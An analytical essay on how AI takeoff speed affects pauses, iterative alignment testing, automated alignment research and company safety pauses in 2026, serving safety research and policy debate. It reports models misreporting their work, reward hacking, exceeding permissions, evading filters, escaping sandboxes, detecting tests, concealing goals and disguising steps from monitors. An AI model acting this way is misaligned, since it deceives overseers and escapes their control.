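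| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 87% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Both pause for 36 months with matched safety research | 1.6% | 1.5% |

A pause of a given length reduces the risk less when takeoff is slow, partly because of the overhang, the research capacity that builds up during the pause. After a 24-month pause, research capacity is four times what it was at the start. Gan's equations imply that the leader then completes the 18-month takeoff in 6.5 months and the 36-month takeoff in 17.5 months. The pause therefore delays the end of takeoff by 12.5 months in the faster case but by only 5.5 months in the slower one.

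Most of the additional risk comes from the follower. For the 36-month pause, it accounts for 8.9 of the 10.3 percentage points of risk. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. By the time the leader finishes the faster takeoff, the follower has about 15 months' worth of safety learning at the leader's normal pace, compared with 18 for a leader that had raced. In the slower takeoff, the follower has about 21 months' worth, compared with 36, and it has longer after the restart to build dangerous systems of its own. If the agreement requires both countries to do the same safety research, the difference between slow and fast takeoff almost disappears.

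These results complicate the usual claim that a slow takeoff favours pauses. People who make that claim mostly mean that governments would have more time to see the danger and agree to stop, which Gan's model does not address. In the model, a pause would need to be longer under a slow takeoff to achieve the same safety, but cooperation would last barely longer, failing after month 19.1 instead of month 18.9.

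The usual claim can still be right about the overall value of working for a pause. Compared with a race, a 24-month pause lowers risk by about 73 percentage points in the faster takeoff and 61 in the slower one. A slow takeoff therefore raises the expected benefit if it makes such a pause more than 1.2 times as likely. That condition seems easy to meet, since governments would struggle to arrange anything in a few months. Supporters of a pause who expect a slow takeoff should still ask for more than a halt of fixed length, and matched safety research looks like the most valuable addition.

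These percentages all assume that the danger ends for both countries when the first one completes takeoff, perhaps because it uses its AI to stop the other's dangerous systems. Gan also calculates the risk if the follower continues. In the 18-month case, a 24-month pause then leaves a 79% risk instead of about 7%, compared with 99% for a race. The follower still has to pass through the most dangerous levels of capability, with less safety research behind it.

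The assumption that a winner can and will protect everyone matters more than takeoff speed. If it holds, a two-year pause achieves most of what is needed. Otherwise, the agreement also has to keep the follower safe after the pause. Plan A tries to do this by publishing safety research and having both countries raise the capability ceiling together. The MIRI draft would keep the halt in place until superintelligence can be built safely.

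## Testing and fixing models in repeated cycles

A pause only gains time, which someone still has to use to make AI systems safe. Developers mostly do this today through iterative alignment, in which they repeatedly test models and fix the failures they find. How much a fast takeoff would hurt this path depends on how many rounds developers can complete while capability is rising fastest, and on whether their tests reveal the failures that matter.

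### One cycle

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, describes the cycle for early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some important fields. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The developer aims as well as it can and relies on several largely independent checks to catch a bad throw:

1. Train. The developer takes a general model and fine-tunes it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
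2. Audit. At several points during fine-tuning, researchers look for signs of dangerous goals in many ways at once, for example by inspecting the model's internal workings or trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. Trace the cause. If they find a warning sign, they search the training data and logs for its source, compare versions saved at different stages and run small experiments.
4. Rewind. They return to a version from before the problem arose and change whatever seems to have caused it.
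5. Retry. They train and audit again until no warning signs remain. If they keep failing in the same way, they change the plan.
6. Monitor. They release the model gradually, keep watching it, and go back to step 3 if new signs appear.

Researchers trace the cause of a problem so that they don't just train away the first symptom. Sometimes the fix is as simple as removing a batch of badly labelled data. Anthropic reports that tests of partly trained versions of its Claude 3.7 model revealed reward hacking on programming tasks, meaning the model earned credit without doing what the task intended. Changes to the fine-tuning partly solved the problem.

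OpenAI went through a larger cycle in 2026. On 28 September, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes misreported its actions and exceeded its permissions in internal tests. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI planned to find the root cause, then retrain from the same base model with rewards for the correct behaviour. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the next version, on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 includes the fix, finding the cause, retraining and retesting took about seven weeks.

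Anthropic wrote its plan with short timelines in mind. A deep science of alignment would let developers predict whether a training method will work, but it could take many years to create, and competition may not allow that much time. Within technical work, a short timeline therefore favours trial and error over theory, even though it allows fewer trials. Anthropic considers it plausible but uncertain that a fairly small number of rounds of testing and fixing will produce a model with no warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The plan depends on both claims.

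Repetition can undermine the second claim. Suppose the audits miss one dangerous model in ten and never reject a safe one. If half of all training attempts produce a dangerous model, then out of 100 attempts, 50 safe models and 5 dangerous ones pass, so 9% of the models that pass are dangerous. If 90 of the 100 attempts produce a dangerous model, 10 safe models and 9 dangerous ones pass, and the share rises to 47%. A long run of failures suggests that most of the developer's attempts produce dangerous models, so it should be more suspicious of a model that passes on the twentieth attempt than of one that passes on the second.

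Developers also adjust their training in response to the audits, which may teach models to pass them. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks could plausibly repeat this cycle thousands of times without weakening the checks much. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of rounds could select a model that evades them.

### What the cycle needs

Repeated testing and fixing works only if failures show up in tests, lessons from one model carry over to the next, and fixes are ready before the next jump in capability. A fast takeoff makes all three conditions harder to meet.

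Some failures show up only after months of ordinary use, because nobody thought to test for them. In a fast takeoff, developers would replace each model before they had watched it for that long. They would also have to rebuild their tests more often, because a new model may recognize a simulation that seemed realistic to earlier ones. OpenAI has found that each generation of models is better at noticing artificial data and other signs of a test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

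Lessons from one model apply best to the next when the two are similar. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, alarmed several safety experts. It reportedly uses a looped design, in which information passes through the same layers of the network repeatedly. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning. A developer that relied on reading its models' reasoning would then need a new way to audit them. If AI systems ran the research, designs could change this much several times in one takeoff.

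Progress can also be lost from one version to the next, even when both share a design. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Developers may need to slow down to have the fix ready in time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so that it could improve isolation, monitoring and alignment training. Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks is a small delay when models improve over many months. Near the end of a fast takeoff, models could change a lot in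 that time, and a company with close rivals would find it much harder to wait.

### Seven cycles, then one

Suppose a cycle takes two months and takeoff lasts 18 months, as in Gan's main case. If progress accelerates so that the second half of the capability gain comes in the last three months, developers have time for seven full cycles during the first half of the gain, which takes 15 months, but only one during the second half.

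This acceleration is not extreme. In the first section's example, where each doubling of research speed takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the first five doublings take almost 17 months and the next five take less than three months.

| Takeoff | Full cycles in the first half of the gain | Full cycles in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months, with the second half of the gain in the last 3 | 7 | 1 |
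| 36 months, with the second half of the gain in the last 6 | 15 | 3 |
| 18 months, with steady progress | 4 | 4 |

The total length of a takeoff is therefore a poor guide to how well iterative alignment will work. Both 18-month takeoffs last as long as nine cycles, but the steady one has room for four cycles in its second half, while the accelerating one has room for only one. Even the accelerating takeoff that lasts twice as long has room for fewer than four. The second half matters most because its systems are the most capable and could do the most damage if a flaw remained.

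Capability also rises more during each cycle as progress accelerates. In the accelerating 18-month case, a two-month cycle covers about 7% of the total capability gain during the first half of that gain and about 33% during the second half. The capability gap between the last system developers understood and the next one they test is then about five times as large, so lessons from the earlier system are less likely to apply to the new one.

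A six-month pause at the start of the last three months would give developers four full cycles to cover the second half instead of one. The same pause a year earlier would give them ten cycles in the first half instead of seven, which would probably help much less. This supports the case made earlier for a late pause, as long as developers can still recognize the right moment and stop.

### How many people work on the problem

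Takeoff speed also affects who does the testing and fixing. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris contrasts an industry-wide effort in a slow takeoff with a small group of worried researchers in a fast one. His example is a set of techniques he had once regarded as the inventions of safety specialists. One uses AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems. In another, called debate, two systems argue against each other and a person judges. He came to think that companies would adopt the simple versions anyway, because a company training a model to answer questions already has a similar model that can help check the answers. On this view, the specialists' contribution was to work out in advance where the simple versions would fail. He was less sure that companies would push the techniques to their limits.

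The events of 2026 fit his picture of a slow takeoff fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to stop their models from cheating, exceeding their instructions or misreporting their work, and they have commercial reasons to do so. But customers who complain when an agent deletes their files would have nothing to complain about if it behaved perfectly until it had an opportunity to do serious harm. So industry's extra effort is likely to go mostly into fixing failures that people can see.

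### Failures that tests do not show

A hidden failure is a dangerous flaw that tests miss, for instance because the model behaves well when it detects a test. Kokotajlo doubts iterative alignment largely because such failures are possible. In the July 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Rodriguez asked him why companies could not keep learning from incidents like the Hugging Face attack and fix problems as they arose. He replied that a very capable system with the wrong goals might realize that its goals were wrong and conceal them until it no longer had to. Developers would then lack the fast, reliable feedback that trial and error requires.

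He also expects delays to add up. Developers may have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and some halts could mean restarting training with a different design. Safety measures might also make training take longer. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone. Part of his argument is that most hard problems take longer than three months, but this point is weaker if AI systems do the research much faster than people could.

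Anthropic's plan assumes, by contrast, that a system would struggle to get past half a dozen good checks. It would have to keep its intentions out of both its written reasoning and the internal features that researchers can inspect. It would also have to tell real opportunities for harm from many staged ones, without being much smarter than the people examining it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring flaw that thorough testing would clearly have missed. This record is limited evidence, because it would not include a flaw that nobody could detect.

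The two positions are closer than they look. Anthropic defends its assumption only for systems around human level, and expects the assumption to start failing once systems are much better than people at reasoning. Systems might stay below that point for years in a slow takeoff but pass it within weeks in a fast one.

Beliefs about hidden failures also determine how much takeoff speed matters. Suppose a stage of takeoff introduces one dangerous flaw. Each cycle has a 50% chance of removing the flaw if testers can see it, and no chance if it is hidden. The table gives the chance that developers remove the flaw.

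| Chance that the flaw is hidden | After 1 cycle | After 4 cycles | After 7 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 30% | 35% | 66% | 69% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% | 10% |

Running four cycles instead of one raises the chance of success by 44 percentage points if tests reveal every flaw, but by only four points if 90% of dangerous flaws are hidden. People who trust the tests to reveal every flaw therefore have a strong reason to want time for more cycles. Someone who thinks most dangerous flaws are hidden would still value a slow takeoff if researchers used it to invent better ways of detecting flaws, since repeating the existing tests would help little.

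### Replacing time with AI labour

Automated researchers could make a short takeoff less of a problem by doing years of work in a few months. Kokotajlo partly agrees. He finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve the problem in a few years. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of testing and improving of methods for evaluating AI. They could also improve methods for detecting scheming, in which a system secretly pursues goals of its own. Relying on them becomes more complicated if they might be scheming themselves.

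Faster researchers shorten only part of a cycle. Suppose a 60-day cycle consists of 40 days of research work and 20 days of training and observation. If AI speeds up only the research work, by a factor of ten, the cycle takes 24 days, and three cycles fit into the last three months of the example takeoff instead of one. Even if the research work took no time at all, only four would fit. To complete seven, developers would need cycles of 13 days, so they would also have to shorten the training and observation.

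Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, measured what AI researchers can already do. Their August study, which came out of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, as follows:

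1. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and proposed a training method, which it had to describe in writing before it saw any results.
2. A monitoring model checked the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the failure. It disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.
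5. The agents shared their results and tried again.

The best methods improved the models on all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

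The agents were compared with 28 human researchers who had an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each researcher spent up to eight hours developing an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which exaggerates how good the winning method is. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. The study is stronger evidence for the value of many quick attempts than for AI having better ideas, and a fast takeoff would require quick attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

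*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that AI agents also outperformed people on the single well-specified problem of training a strong model with only a weaker one as its supervisor.

In another part of the August study, a weaker system worked on a stronger one, as it would have to during takeoff. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are close in general capability, at 156 and 158 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, so the result is encouraging for a takeoff in small steps but is little evidence about one in large steps.

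All these results concern failures that researchers can already measure. There may be no test for a new or rare failure, which leaves the agents with no measure to improve on. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each attempt would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. An earlier version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title limits the claim to well-characterized failures.

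The agents sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by luck, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

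### Errors without any scheming

Automated research could also go wrong when the researchers are honest. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next is safe. They argue that this plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

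Nobody can directly measure what a very powerful system would do if it could cause serious harm, so researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal. They then have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same mistake. If five studies each had an independent 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, all five would miss it about 0.03% of the time. But if they relied on the same false assumption, they could all miss it. AI systems that do research are especially likely to share errors if they had the same training. Human approval also shapes that training, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice.

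Scientists usually correct such errors through further work. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on this process, because they might discover their mistake only when a dangerous system is released.

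The risk grows with the number of generations. If each assessment has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is 60%. A fast takeoff could involve that many generations in a few months and leave people little time to recheck the early ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite signs that models already misrepresent their work. When developers gave them impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished.

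### The evidence from tests in 2026

The record on visible failures is mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse, but OpenAI caught the problem in internal tests and withheld the model. This episode supports the claim that developers can detect ordinary failures, though it gives less support to the claim that each repair builds on the last.

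GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, according to the passages of OpenAI's report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That fault resembles the misreporting that helped keep GPT-6.1 off the market. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Capability therefore rose while most alignment scores stayed about the same, but both sets of scores come from OpenAI, and two months is too short to establish a trend.

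Evidence on hidden failures is harder to obtain, and much of it concerns the tools for finding them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. This weakens one of the main checks that might reveal a hidden flaw, though it does not show that the model has one. The model also has better test scores, so someone worried mainly about visible failures could reasonably see it as progress, while someone worried about hidden ones could see it as a step back.

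Models that detect tests are a more direct problem. In November, OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of the real ones, Infobae reports. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, though they should have done better if they were behaving well just for examiners.

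The models' guesses about what the examiners wanted seem to explain this result. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly and that six models is a small sample.

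This study is mainly evidence about visible failures, since it shows that a test can exaggerate a problem and lead developers to waste a cycle on the wrong repair. It is also indirect evidence about hidden failures. A model that concealed its goals would need to distinguish tests from real work and change its behaviour accordingly, and these models did both to some extent. But they sometimes mistook real work for a test, and a concealing model that was often unsure would have to behave well in much of its real work too. That protection may not last, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

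Developers can respond by making their tests less predictable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes audits that stress-test a model, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. The company gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and made up records without telling the user. Such audits can expose some hidden failures, but nobody can tell from the results how many remain.

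Researchers can estimate that number only by planting flaws. Anthropic recommends that a team with full knowledge of the checks deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. If the team succeeds, the developer learns which checks to improve. If it fails, that is only weak evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many ways that the team did not try.

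## What gains when time is short: company action and state-led races

Testing makes AI safer only if somebody acts on a bad result, and the developer can usually act first. OpenAI now has a system called Control Room that stops a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. Before a model in a research task produces output, the software running it must get permission from Control Room. The AI model that monitors a training run can also trigger a stop. The EU, by contrast, took more than five years to acquire its powers over OpenAI's models.

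Companies can act quickly because few people have to agree, and those people already run the organisation that has to carry out the decision. A state-led race shares some of these advantages because a government can start one without a foreign partner, and the companies, data centres and defence agencies it would draw on already exist. Both paths rank higher when time is short because short timelines weaken the case for treaties and new laws more, not because either path becomes safer.

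Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that companies should voluntarily set common standards before Congress acts, because laws can take a long time while AI advances very quickly. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also warned that within six to 12 months, capable agents with the wrong goals could hijack large networks of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. On that forecast, even a new law as quick as New York's RAISE Act would arrive too late.

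### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by how much political will there is to prevent a catastrophe, and so by how much time safety researchers get. He also includes a Plan E.

| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Estimated risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with a slow and controlled takeoff | 7% |
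| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it for safety | 1 to 3 years | Between A and E |
| C | The leading company is willing to spend its lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | Between A and E |
| D | A small team inside a company has limited computing power and little support | Almost none | Between A and E |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | None | 75% |

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" scenario fits the description of Plan A. Plans C and D are both forms of company action, but Plan C requires convincing the company's leaders to give up months of advantage, while Plan D needs only a few employees with some computing power. Both aim at a handoff, in which people let AI systems take over the safety research once those systems seem trustworthy enough. Greenblatt expects a handoff under Plan C to be fast and possibly "janky".

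He recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, even though risk alone would favor everyone working towards Plan A, because he also considers how likely each situation is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the future looks like Plan D, and that good work inside companies would lower the risk in that case by four percentage points (both figures are invented). That work would lower the overall risk by two points. Moving the world from Plan E to Plan A would lower the risk by 68 points, so a campaign for Plan A would have to raise that plan's chance by almost three points to do as much good. The increase would have to be larger if Plan A replaced Plan C or D instead of Plan E.

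Someone who expects 15 years might think three points are easily achievable. With two years, a few hundred people who already work at the leading companies may be a better audience than two governments. Plan E calls for different work again, because there is no team to support until someone creates the will to form one.

A company that follows Plan C has to choose when to stop advancing its AI and use its lead for safety work. If it stops early, people can probably still control its systems even if they turn out to be hostile. If it continues until AI is nearly able to take over the safety research, it could lose control before then, but it keeps more of its lead for making the handoff safe. Some researchers who have planned for this case prefer the later stop. Either way, the company has little time for the work. One writer guesses that a company with a three-month lead would need 25 to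 125 years' worth of intellectual progress to build extremely powerful AI safely, or 100 to 500 times its lead. The writer therefore argues for an early handoff, so that AI systems can do most of that work.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, people could mostly only speculate about whether companies would give up months of progress. Since then, OpenAI has paused training twice and withheld a model, and Anthropic has delayed one.

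| Company | What it stopped | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | It had hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold by 18 August, restarted on 28 August | Smaller runs had to provide evidence of safeguards and alignment first |
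| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | It had repaired flaws that its own agents found |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently | It released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | Still in force in early December |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and usually comes after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, a demand that continues after the pause. According to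 刘's *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), Sam Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

The September pause began after an agent in training got around a network filter and reached an outside chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and stopped similar work on its most capable models, but ChatGPT and its other public services kept running.

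OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. It repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, ending that pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

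Anthropic had its own incidents that summer. It froze some of its training environments, paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, according to 北京商报. The pause in higher-risk environments lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By contrast, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that, according to Amodei, no incident prompted the later delay to pretraining, and Anthropic will extend it if progress on safety is unsatisfactory in January.

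None of these training halts has yet reached Plan C's minimum of two months. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days. Anthropic's six-week halt would reach the minimum with an extension of less than three weeks.

The companies also spent much of the time on security rather than on the work Plan C calls for. OpenAI mostly worked on isolation and monitoring. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved sensitive training to isolated computers, although it also moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety-related teams, with more than 100 employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Better security helps Plan C, because a company whose model is stolen loses its lead, but it does little to make an AI system trustworthy enough to take over the research.

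These pauses are still better evidence for company action than a promise would be. The months Greenblatt describes are meant for a more dangerous stage than the present one, so a company might reasonably save a longer pause for later. Anthropic's delay is the more encouraging precedent, because a company that stops only after an incident would not stop for a hidden failure.

### A lead of only a few months

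A company can pause development without falling behind only if the pause is shorter than its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week pause would use up almost half of a three-month lead. A nine-month pause would put a company with that lead behind its American rivals and perhaps behind some Chinese ones.

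A lead of a given length also represents more progress as development speeds up. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a developer that delays six weeks gives up about as much progress as it would have in 12 weeks a year earlier.

Amodei said Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Four months is within Plan C's range, but delaying a release does not by itself stop a developer from using the model to build a better one. Anthropic accepts that keeping a model inside the company does not remove the danger, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports.

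For that reason, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

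The effect of such a wait depends on takeoff speed. Suppose each model does most of the work of building the next one. If a new generation would otherwise arrive every two months, a 14-day wait lengthens the interval by about a quarter, and a wait of 60 to 90 days at least doubles it. If generations are a year apart, the 14-day wait adds only about 4%, and the longer wait about 16% to 25%. The rule would slow progress most in a fast takeoff, provided companies kept to it when the stakes were highest.

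There is some reason to doubt that they would. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The delay in November shows that the company will sometimes stop with rivals close behind, but the policy allows it to continue when it has no significant lead, which is likely in a fast takeoff.

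Company action needs the least time to organise, but it can still fail because companies think they have no time to spare. The worked example earlier gave it a 50% chance of being ready in both scenarios, assuming that companies' willingness to act does not depend on how much time they have. If close competition lowered that chance below 37.5% in the short scenario, iterative alignment would rank above company action even there.

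An agreement among companies could solve this problem, since none would fall behind the others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers accept a common ceiling on capability until they can monitor their models better. He suggests perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as a partial measure of capability. But developers calculate it on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the score, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support, which brings back part of the delay that company action was meant to avoid.

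Amodei (2026) doesn't regard voluntary measures as enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposes federal rules on testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development, and presents Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards them. He still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Outsiders inside the companies

A company can easily exaggerate a pause that only it can see. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. However, Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Commentators similarly complained that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's August pause was for safety or because a training run had gone badly.

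Embedded evaluators are meant to help with this. They are independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea on 12 September, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Both companies had agreements with outside groups within about ten weeks, far less time than it takes to set up a regulator.

Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic cannot block METR's reports, but it can ask for the removal of narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

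OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised.

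Financial ties and employees' fear of dismissal could both weaken the arrangement. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and that already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators say that nobody should assess a company while doing other significant business with it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

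Evaluators are also limited by the tests they use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that test results provide little evidence about behaviour outside the test settings. Embedded staff can probably establish whether a company paused and what it did with the time, but they are less able to establish that the pause was long enough, and they have no power to order a longer one.

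### The case for a state-led race

A government that wants more than a few months for safety work can try to build a longer lead. The argument for a state-led race is that a country two years ahead can pause for 18 months, work on the safety of its systems and still finish first. A country with a rival close behind may feel it has to choose between launching unsafe AI and letting the rival launch first. This reasoning helps explain why Strategic Advantage did well on short timelines in SammyDMartin and colleagues' map.

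Plan B describes the version in which the US government uses its lead well. To reach the plan's one to three years, the government would have to lengthen the present lead over China. If the United States is nine months ahead and then stops, and China gains no speed by learning from American work, China catches up in nine months at its current speed. If restrictions on chips halve that speed, it needs 18 months. A government can impose such restrictions and protect models from foreign spies, and it could combine several companies' computing power in one project.

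Amodei accepts part of this argument without proposing a state takeover. He wants tighter controls on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and stronger measures against theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. He also thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment. Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the aim as slowing capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. His proposal would therefore widen the lead over China while slowing the leader, and it includes an attempt to coordinate with China.

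### Why the lead may not buy safety

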